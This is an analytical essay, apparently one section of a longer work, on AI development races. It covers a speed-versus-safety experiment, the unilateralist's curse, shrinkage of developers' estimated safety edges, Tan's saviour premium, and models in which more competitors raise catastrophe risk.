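The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose directly between speed and safety. The 340 people who completed the race were recruited online and played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

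Only players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in it. Choosing Unsafe more often raised this risk. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who did so half the time faced half of that.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time, excluding the first round. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. How willing people were to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The screen showed their current risk in every round, so they can't have chosen Unsafe merely because they didn't know it.

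The rules of the race help explain why, because two players can end up in a race that is bad for both without either misjudging the risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe, but can expect only 6.8 if both always choose Unsafe. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe loses the race and earns 5.4.

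After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence was weaker (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be less safe than others from the start.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves showed no such pattern. Falling behind may make people less careful, but this experiment provides only preliminary evidence.

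If developers also respond to their rivals' carelessness, a company can't estimate its future risk from its present habits alone. It may be more careful than its rivals today but relax its own standards once one of them starts cutting corners. Its safety advantage would then shrink just when the careful-entrant argument depends on it most.

### Who pays for the mistake

In all of these studies, players who misjudge their chances risk only their own earnings, apart from the ordinary harm that competitors do to one another. In the AI race game, a player could escape the danger by losing. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe in one round and Unsafe in the other eight would lose narrowly, keep 16.6 units and face no risk of a setback. Coming second in a real AI race would offer no such protection if the winner's system caused a catastrophe. An overconfident AI developer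 puts other people at risk, including those who never agreed to it.

The experiments on entry, like the entrepreneurs' survey, concern people's chances of winning, and none of them asked people whether they were safer than their rivals. A company could be realistic about its chances of winning but badly wrong about its safety.

Ordinary markets correct overconfidence about winning, at least roughly. A restaurant owner who overrates his cooking runs out of money. But an AI company that overrates its safety may still have excellent products and rising profits, because its customers pay for what its models can do. If it survives and grows, that shows it was right about its commercial prospects, but is little evidence of how much risk it creates.

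A good outcome wouldn't establish that a developer's risk estimate was right either. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's catastrophe risk is equally likely to be 10%, as the developer believes, or 27%. The developer then builds the decisive system and there is no catastrophe. That would happen 90% of the time if the risk was 10% and 73% if it was 27%, so the probability that the developer was right rises only from 50% to about 55%. A catastrophe would be the strongest evidence against the developer's estimate.

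## The unilateralist's curse

Too many developers may join the race even if none of them is overconfident and none wants the prize for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen when each member of a group is able to take some action alone. The members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the action would help. If each acts on their own judgement, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for the whole group, so harmful actions happen too often.

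In one example from "The Unilateralist's Curse", twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that it would be a mistake, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everybody. In a real case from 1859, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

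The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned more like a careful entrant. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed that other scientists could work this out too, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He had misjudged whether a rival would build the weapon and how safe it would be in his own side's hands, which are premises 1 and 2 of the careful-entrant argument. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was wrong.

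### The formula

Suppose N agents could each undertake an initiative whose true value is V. V is positive if the initiative would help and negative if it would do harm. Each agent sees only V plus a random error, and acts if the result is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero.

If V is negative, an agent acts wrongly only when its error is large enough to outweigh V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the probability of acting wrongly is

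p = 1 − F(−V)

Each agent correctly holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. So the probability that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an agent acts wrongly when its error is above +1, which has a probability of about 16%.

| Number of agents | Chance that at least one undertakes the harmful initiative |
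|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Mistakes in the other direction rarely change the outcome. If V were +1, the five agents would miss the opportunity only if all of them underestimated V by more than 1, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the five will average about $123 million, so a company that wins by bidding its own estimate will usually overpay. More bidders make this worse, because the highest estimate gets further above the true value even as the average of the independent estimates gets closer to it.

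### Why curing overconfidence would not be enough

The agents in this model are neither biased nor selfish. Any one of them, deciding alone, would be as likely to underestimate the initiative's value as to overestimate it. Even without overplacement or optimism, the people who run AI companies would still disagree, and the person with the most favourable estimate would still determine whether the initiative went ahead.

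Optimism bias, which in the model is an error that averages more than zero, makes matters worse. If each agent overestimates V by 0.5 on average, a lone agent's chance of acting wrongly rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%. For five agents to have the same 16% risk as a single unbiased one, each would have to *underestimate* V by about 0.8 on average. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats optimism bias as a separate problem from the curse because it can mislead even a single agent.

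Larger random errors can be as harmful as optimism. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, with no bias, the chance that at least one of five agents acts also rises from 58% to 84%. This is a concern for AI, where estimates of catastrophe risk differ enormously and there is no past AI catastrophe to check them against.

In the original model of Bostrom and colleagues, all the agents are equally cautious, and the one that acts has received a misleadingly good estimate. A company could therefore be as careful as any of its rivals and still be the one that makes the mistake. Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to the AI race and write that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. That can also happen, but for a different reason, which is that a less cautious developer accepts risks that others would refuse.

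### How well the model fits AI companies

The model assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, and that one agent acting alone is enough to make it happen. Some decisions about AI fit both assumptions. For example, if five companies discover the same dangerous technique, any one of them can publish it, and it becomes public no matter which one does.

Joining the race fits the unilateralist's curse less well. According to the careful-entrant argument, the value of entry depends on who enters. Several developers can also enter, each adding to the effects of the others.

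The model still applies to the part of the decision that developers have in common. In the inequality for entry, q(R − r) > c, the safety edge R − r differs between developers, but c, the risk added by speeding up the race, may be about the same for any entrant of a given size. The developers are also all trying to judge the same fact, which is whether somebody else would build the system anyway.

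Suppose five groups of safety-minded researchers are each thinking of founding a company. Each would have a 20% chance of winning and would be 5 points safer than the likely winner, so its entry would remove 1 point of risk. But each entry would also add 2 points, so the true value of entry is −1 point. The groups' estimates of c are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chance that at least one group enters is again 58%, even though all five judged their own safety correctly. Sometimes more than one will enter. If each entry does the same harm, the expected increase in risk is 0.79 points, compared with 0.58 if only the first entry mattered.

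Safety advantages differ from the value of cooling the planet because each developer is estimating a separate quantity, its own advantage over the others. If nineteen of the twenty countries had favoured cooling the planet, the twentieth would have had good reason to think it a sound idea. But if four of five developers have entered because each believes it is the safest, their decisions give the fifth no evidence in favour of entering.

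Real companies also have commercial interests. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested agent can go wrong because what is good for it may be bad for everyone else, and because it may overestimate what it would gain. Good intentions would remove the conflict of interest, but the agent could still make errors of judgement.

### Shrinking an estimated safety edge

When developers decide whether to enter by estimating their own safety edges, those that enter will tend to be the ones that overestimated their edges. Suppose the true edges of possible developers average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Zero is a reasonable average because the developers are comparing themselves with one another. Suppose each developer's estimate also contains an unbiased error with the same standard deviation.

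If every developer with a positive estimate enters, the entrants will believe, on average, that they have an edge of about 11 points, when the real average is under 6. A quarter of them will be more dangerous than the developers they hope to displace. The estimates are unbiased across the whole group, but developers who overestimate their edge are more likely to enter than those who underestimate it.

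A developer can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to move its estimate towards the average, as in the earlier example of overprecision. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If s is the standard deviation of the true edges and e is the standard deviation of the errors, then

Best estimate of the edge = estimated edge × s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are equal, the developer should halve its estimate. For example, if both variances are 1, it should treat an estimated edge of +2 as +1. Tan's saviour premium is proportional to the gap in safety, so it would halve too.

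Shrinking the estimates can change the decision. In the earlier illustration, a developer with a 20% chance of winning needed an edge of more than 5 points to justify adding 1 point of risk. If developers take their estimates at face value, 36% of them will enter, and about two-fifths of those will have a true edge below 5 points. If they shrink their estimates, only the 24% with original estimates above 10 points will enter. Some of these will still have a true edge below 5 points, but the correction keeps out the developers with estimates between 5 and 10, whose entry would on average have increased the risk.

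How much a developer should shrink its estimate depends on how much developers really differ. Suppose a developer estimates its edge at 20 points and the standard deviation of its error is 10. If true edges vary widely across developers, with a standard deviation of 20, it should shrink its estimate only to 16 and enter. If they vary little, with a standard deviation of 5, it should shrink its estimate to 4 and stay out. Nobody has measured how much AI developers differ in catastrophe risk, so a company can't look up the right correction. It can at least ask what it would have to believe about its industry for a 20-point edge to be plausible.

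Shrinkage doesn't correct for bias. A developer that suspects it has been 10 points too optimistic should subtract those 10 points first and then shrink what remains. With s and e equal, an estimate of 20 drops to 10 and then shrinks to 5.

Shrinkage doesn't remove the original curse either, because the agents in that model act whenever their estimate is above zero, and halving a positive estimate leaves it positive. Each agent also needs to account for what the others have seen.

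### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to act, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They suggest several ways to do this. The table shows how five agents would do under different rules, with the same normally distributed errors as before.

| Rule | Harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V = +1) does not |
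|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Agents pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Sharing evidence works best because it uses everyone's information. But it takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information is itself dangerous, as it would be for scientists deciding whether to publish a way to make HIV airborne. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside AI labs that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is permissible.

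Agents who can't communicate can still require a higher estimate of the action's value, V, before they act. In an auction, a sensible bidder asks what the item is likely to be worth if their own bid is the highest, and bids less. Likewise, an agent who could act alone should ask what V is likely to be if everyone else has decided against acting.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case where V has a mean of 0 and both V and the errors have a variance of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above about 1. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. In the two-agent case, an agent whose estimate is 0.54 would expect V to be 0.27 based on that estimate alone. But its decision matters only if the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, since otherwise the other agent will act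 anyway. Taking that into account lowers the expected value to 0.

Agents can calculate the threshold only if they all know how many of them there are, how large their errors tend to be and what rule the others are following. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. An AI company might not even know how many others are considering the same step.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on this remedy. It points out that the curse affects only agents who follow their own impression without asking when their choice would matter. A rational agent might reason that if nobody else is willing to act, they must all have seen something bad, so it should hold back. But the others will reason the same way and hold back regardless of what they have seen, so the agent can learn nothing from their inaction and has only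 its own impression to go on.

Agents can escape this loop by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the essay's example, 15 agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. A harmful action then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression, and the agents miss a good action 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only 1.7% of the time, whether the action is harmful or good, so agents who can hold a vote have little reason to randomise.

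Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a more general result for identical agents who can't communicate. If they all follow the strategy that is best for the group, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. Well-meaning developers would therefore have no reason to abandon such a strategy once they had all adopted it, provided they wanted the same things.

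Some evidence suggests that organisations can make this kind of correction. The LessWrong essay cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms were impressively rational. But a firm that bids in many auctions can learn from overpaying, while an AI company is founded only once and can't learn from repeated attempts how often its safety estimates were too high.

**Deferring to others.** An agent can also keep its own opinion but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the group no longer acts on its most optimistic estimate, although it is exposed to the tallest person's mistakes.

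Existing laws and customs are a more acceptable authority where they cover the question. Where they don't, people can create a procedure for deciding it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. If a real vote is impossible, a developer can try to predict how the others would vote and follow the predicted majority.

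The result of a vote depends on who takes part. A vote among those able to undertake an initiative leaves out people who judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among frontier AI developers would therefore leave out anyone who decided years ago that building such systems was too dangerous, as well as the people who bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting everyone affected take part. They also consider excluding any party that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

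By September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A national government could lift the curse among its own companies, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving the matter to national laws recreates the problem between countries. The country with the most favourable view of an initiative is then the most likely to allow it.

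### Breaking a joint pause

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. The veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council works the same way.

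The unilateralist's curse could end a joint pause in AI development. Suppose five developers agree to pause, the pause has a true value of +1, and each developer estimates that value with a standard error of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the pause does more harm than good, perhaps because it thinks safety research needs newer models. If any developer that reaches this conclusion resumes work, and one defection is enough to end the pause, the pause has a 58% chance of collapsing. If the developers reconsider a year later on fresh evidence, the pause has only about an 18% chance of surviving both decisions.

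AI companies usually describe a different problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no lab could afford to slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer breaks the pause because it benefits from doing so. Penalties and inspections can change that incentive. But a developer that believes the pause is making everyone less safe may break it without expecting any benefit, and may consider the penalty worth accepting.

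The remedy is for each developer to require much stronger evidence before leaving the pause. Under the same assumptions as the earlier thresholds, a developer in a group of four should leave only if it estimates the value of continuing the pause at below about −1. It should also ask why the other three, who want the same thing, still think the pause is worthwhile.

Joint pauses are especially vulnerable to the curse because no developer can create one alone, but any developer can end one. If a single developer underestimates the benefits of pausing, it can restart the race for everyone. Overestimating those benefits has a smaller effect, since a developer can stop only its own work.

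### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

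Their replies vary in strength. People may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included the public might have supported him. More importantly, if people in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have done some good by offsetting that opposite fault. That would be a reason to be cautious about removing the curse today wherever such deference remains. In the 2013 version, they compare removing only the curse to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

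*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, argues that this deference is still strong. Its examples of valuable unilateral action include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Dissenters still face punishment, lawsuits and the loss of funding or promotion, and the essay warns that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. It argues that people who want to stop someone from acting should explain the specific harm they fear instead of appealing to such a principle.

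This is a good objection to using the curse as an all-purpose reason for doing nothing. It is less persuasive about AI companies, which often don't face the obstacles it lists. OpenAI's founders launched their alternative to Google with a $1 billion funding commitment. The examples also differ in how much harm a mistake could have done. Semmelweis could have stopped telling doctors to wash their hands if it hadn't helped, and Schindler and Tubman mainly risked their own lives. Only Petrov's decision could have contributed to a disaster for millions of people if he had been wrong. A commenter on the essay suggests that unilateral action may be good until a technology arrives whose effects nobody can undo, and another replies that people in every age could have said this about their own time.

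Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. Individual judgements don't have to be correct if someone else checks them before they do much damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs may be wrong about their own prospects, but society gains from their attempts.

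Armstrong names three situations in which such checks are weak: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. His example of the first is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where the researchers relied on reviews designed for ordinary science. Rare disasters also leave little data, so experts depend on models that disagree with one another, and larger disagreements strengthen the curse. For the second, he points to the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution and nothing stopped a company from putting lead in petrol. Armstrong thought future AI would belong to all three categories and so require extra caution.

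The principle could also help the wrong people. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could destroy it by leaving. The public is better off if the bosses don't defer to one another. AI companies that learn to act together on safety might use the same habits to keep out competitors or resist regulation, which is part of why antitrust law makes them wary of cooperating. Including outsiders in the vote would reduce this danger, but the companies would have to give up more control than in a vote among themselves.

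## How each new entrant weakens the argument for entering

Each company that joins the race changes the decision for the next one, although a developer deciding whether to join usually treats the other developers as fixed. A new entrant speeds up the race and leaves later entrants with a smaller chance of winning. If it really is careful, it also lowers the average risk posed by the companies that a later entrant would displace, so the later entrant has less to improve on.

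### One incumbent and a queue of careful companies

An invented example shows how much these changes matter. One incumbent has a catastrophe risk of 30%, and other companies decide one after another whether to join the race. Each entry adds 1 percentage point of risk by making the race faster. Everyone in the race is equally likely to win, so a company that joins n others has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of winning.

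Suppose each newcomer believes that its own risk is 10% and everyone else's is 30%. It makes no exception for earlier newcomers, although they said the same about themselves. By the entry condition, it expects to reduce the total risk by

20/(n + 1) − 1 points

The first newcomer estimates that joining the race lowers the risk by 9 points, and the second estimates 5.7. The estimates stay positive until the race has 19 developers, and a twentieth would estimate a reduction of exactly zero. All 18 newcomers think they have made the world safer. Their estimated reductions add up to about 33 points, more than the 30 points of risk that existed before any of them joined.

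Now suppose the newcomers really are at 10% and believe one another. With n developers present, one has a risk of 30% and the rest have 10%, so the average is 10 + 20/n. The next newcomer's safety edge is only 20/n, and its gain is

20/(n(n + 1)) − 1 points

Once three companies have joined, a fourth would gain nothing by joining. The incumbent, which everyone feared would win and be reckless, now has only a 1 in 4 chance of winning, and total risk has fallen from 30% to 18%.

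In the third case, newcomers think they are at 10% and trust nobody, but are really at 25%. They are still safer than the incumbent, but by 5 points rather than 20. They join as readily as in the first case, because their decisions depend on what they believe.

| Developers in the race | Gain the next one sees if it trusts nobody | Gain it sees if it trusts earlier entrants | Total risk if entrants are really at 10% | Total risk if entrants are really at 25% |
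|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 18.7% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| 19 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 29.1% | 43.3% |

Distrust does harm even when every newcomer is right about itself. If 18 companies at 10% all join because none believes the others, the total risk is 29%, and the extra speed cancels nearly all the benefit of their care. Partial trust helps a good deal. If each newcomer gives every earlier one an even chance of being at 10%, the newcomer's gain is 10/n − 1, and entry stops at ten developers.

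In the last column, the first newcomer is right to join, even though it believes its safety edge is four times its actual size. It has an even chance of winning, so its actual 5-point edge removes 2.5 points of risk, while its speed adds 1. The second newcomer is as safe as the first, but it has only a 1 in 3 chance of winning, and half of that chance comes at the first newcomer's expense. It therefore removes only 0.8 points and adds 1. The policy of joining whenever you're confident of being much safer than everyone else lowers risk once and then raises it 17 times. Total risk is back at 30% after four entries and reaches about 43% after eighteen.

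Whether the first newcomer shares the blame for that 43% depends on what the others would have done without it. If they joined because it showed that a small, careful company could raise the money, their entries are part of the harm it did. If another company is always waiting to take its place, staying out achieves nothing, because eighteen others join anyway and the total is the same. In that case, it would help if all of them followed a different policy.

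The final damage depends surprisingly little on how much risk each entry adds. If each entry added half a point, newcomers who trust nobody would keep joining until there were 39 developers, together adding 19 points of risk through speed. If each added 2 points, they would stop at nine developers, having added 16 points. In both cases, they keep joining until the risk from extra speed has used up most of the 20-point advantage each believes it has, so that belief largely determines the damage.

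In practice, the queue would stop before 19, because few groups can pay for frontier models and a latecomer's chance of winning is usually worse than an equal share. The change in whom an entrant displaces is more realistic. OpenAI's founders had one main rival in mind in 2015, but a company founded on the same argument now would take much of its chance of winning from companies whose founders also set out to be careful.

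### The saviour premium

Tan's preprint, from 2025 and revised in 2026, derives the saviour premium from the payoffs of its two players. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gets its whole value V. If the system isn't safe, both players lose D. The probability of a safe outcome, p, is 1 minus the developer's catastrophe risk. A player expects these payoffs:

Going first: p_self × V − (1 − p_self) × D − I

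Letting the rival go first: −(1 − p_rival) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives

Advantage of going first = p_self × V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium, and D drops out of the decision if the players are equally safe.

Suppose D is 1,000, and each player puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.7. Each then estimates its own premium at 200. But the two true premiums always add up to zero. If player A's true chance is 0.9 and player B's is 0.7, for example, A's premium is 200 and B's is −200. The players' estimates add up to 400, so their combined overestimate is 400.

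The premium does no harm when beliefs are accurate. If deployment costs 100 and both players know that A is at 0.9 and B at 0.7, B prefers to go first only if the system is worth more than about 429, while A prefers to go first even if the system is worth nothing. The safer player therefore deploys, as in the careful-entrant argument. The premium becomes harmful when B also believes that it is the one at 0.9.

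Greater fear of catastrophe then makes both of them hurry. In the table, the beliefs stay at 0.9 and 0.7 and the cost stays at 100. Only the loss from a catastrophe changes.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Saviour premium | System value above which going first beats following | System value above which going first has a positive payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 111 | 111 |
| 200 | 40 | 67 | 133 |
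| 400 | 80 | 22 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 200 | Below zero | 222 |

As the feared loss grows, a system must be worth more for a player to expect any benefit from deploying it, but the player will deploy a less valuable system to avoid coming second. In the bottom row, a player who deploys a system worth 50 expects to lose 155, but does so anyway because it expects to lose 300 if the rival deploys first. Tan calls the range of values where players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region exists even between equally safe players, and the saviour premium widens it.

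"Fear" here means fear of how bad a catastrophe would be. Fear of how likely one is can work differently. If a player doubles its estimates of both risks, from 10% and 30% to 20% and 60%, the gap doubles and so does the premium. If it adds 10 points to both, the premium stays the same. A player convinced that any developer would fail sees no premium. The premium is largest for people who think that a catastrophe would be terrible, that a rival would probably cause one and that they themselves probably wouldn't.

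### When fear slows a developer down

Tan compares only going first and following, leaving out the possibility that neither player deploys. Tan therefore assumes the first premise of the careful-entrant argument, that someone will build the system anyway.

The model is easy to extend. Let m be the probability that the rival deploys if this player waits. The terms that contain D then become

D × [m(1 − p_rival) − (1 − p_self)]

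With the same numbers, that is 1,000 × (0.3m − 0.1). If the rival is certain to deploy, it equals 200, as before. It falls to zero when the chance that the rival deploys is one in three. At lower chances it is negative, and a greater fear of catastrophe makes the player *less* willing to deploy. Tan makes a related point about a standoff between two nuclear powers, where the side that holds back survives as long as the threat of retaliation deters the other. A more destructive war is then a stronger reason not to start one.

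The player with the system worth 50 loses 155 if it deploys, whatever its rival does. If it holds back, it loses nothing when its rival also holds back, but 300 when its rival deploys. It therefore does whatever it expects its rival to do. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects of the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, reaches the same result for two equally safe sides. In its model, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom is high enough, and the chance required falls as doom gets worse relative to the value of winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough.

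This means two developers that each think they are the safer one could still hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so. But a developer that thinks its rival is careless about safety will probably also doubt that the rival will hold back. It is therefore likely to overestimate m for the same reason it overestimates the gap.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that greater danger can restrain developers even when they care only about profit. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. The firms race if the danger is low, and may race or hold back if it is intermediate. If it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. In one stable pattern, the leader goes a chosen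 distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

The two models produce opposite results partly because they describe different moments. In Tan's model, a system is ready, and delaying it does nothing to make the rival's version safer. In the other, a leader that pauses lowers the danger at once and can start again if its rival catches up. A developer several years from a decisive system is closer to the second situation. However, both firms in that model are equally dangerous at a given level of capability, so neither has a saviour premium. The model therefore can't show whether they would still hold back if each thought itself the safer one.

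### Does the premium formalise the unilateralist's curse?

Tan presents the lower threshold for deployment as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. In both, a well-meaning agent can do harm by acting alone, but the mechanisms differ. The curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe comes from random errors in judging an action that is worth the same whoever takes it. Tan's model has no random errors, and its saviour premium exists only because the outcome depends on who acts. The agents also want the prize for themselves. If both players in Tan's example see a premium of 200, they err in the same direction, toward overplacement.

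The curse would appear if the model included random errors. Suppose two equally safe players each estimate the gap between them without bias, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the one that sees the larger advantage for itself deploys first. The larger estimate will average about 5.6 points. With D at 1,000, the player that deploys acts on an average premium of about 56, though the true premium is zero and neither player is biased. We can use Tan's formula to calculate how much that error matters, but not to explain where it comes from.

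Assuming only two players affects the size of each premium more than their sum. Tan argues that the harm from a catastrophe would still cancel out with more players, because everyone bears it whoever deploys, and this is right if the players are equally safe. If they differ, each has to compare itself with whoever would otherwise go first. When its rivals are equally likely to do so, it compares itself with their average, and the true premiums of all the players still add up to zero. Five developers who each estimate their premium at 200 have therefore overestimated by 1,000 in total. But if a player at 0.9 has one rival at 0.7 and another at 0.9, its true premium is 100, half of what it would be against the rival at 0.7 alone, so a second careful developer has the same effect here as in the queue of entrants.

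The assumption that the winner takes everything matters more, because Tan's preferred remedy is to share the prize. When the players are equally safe, an equal split removes the incentive to go first, and the suicide region disappears. Sharing V does nothing to the saviour premium, though, because the premium doesn't contain V. With an equal split and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.7, the advantage of going first is

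0.1 × V − 100 + 200

A developer that believes its rivals are less careful sees a benefit in beating them even if the system is worth nothing. A windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profits, could slow developers racing for money, but not one racing to save the world from its rivals.

Liability has a similar weakness. In Tan's model of equally safe players, making the first to deploy liable for twice the cost of a catastrophe makes it wait as long as a planner acting for both players would. Here, that liability would be 2,000. A player that puts its own risk at 10% expects to pay 200, which only cancels its saviour premium. It will still deploy a system worth 111, while a planner who agreed with its 10% estimate would wait for one worth 333. Tan also accepts that no company could post collateral on that scale.

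### More competitors in other models

In the queue of entrants, a new company speeds up the race but doesn't change how careful the others are. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that extra teams usually lead the others to cut their precautions.

Teams in the model have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. Going from the lowest capability to the highest helps a team as much as dropping all precautions when μ is 1, and five times as much when μ is 5. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for teams that regard a rival's success as half as bad as a disaster.

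| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In one of these situations, extra teams make the race safer. When capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. With five teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues think this exception has little practical use, and recommend encouraging teams to merge. AI companies know a good deal about one another from released models and published test results, so the bottom row probably fits them better than the middle one.

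No team in this model thinks it is more careful than the rest. Extra teams raise the risk because each team has more rivals who might overtake it. A careful entrant may therefore make its rivals more dangerous as well as faster, and it may also have to cut its own precautions to keep up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives goes up. They also find that each firm can expect AGI to leave it better off only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to be worse off when AGI arrives. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe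 would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but it doesn't require any firm to believe that it is safer than the others.

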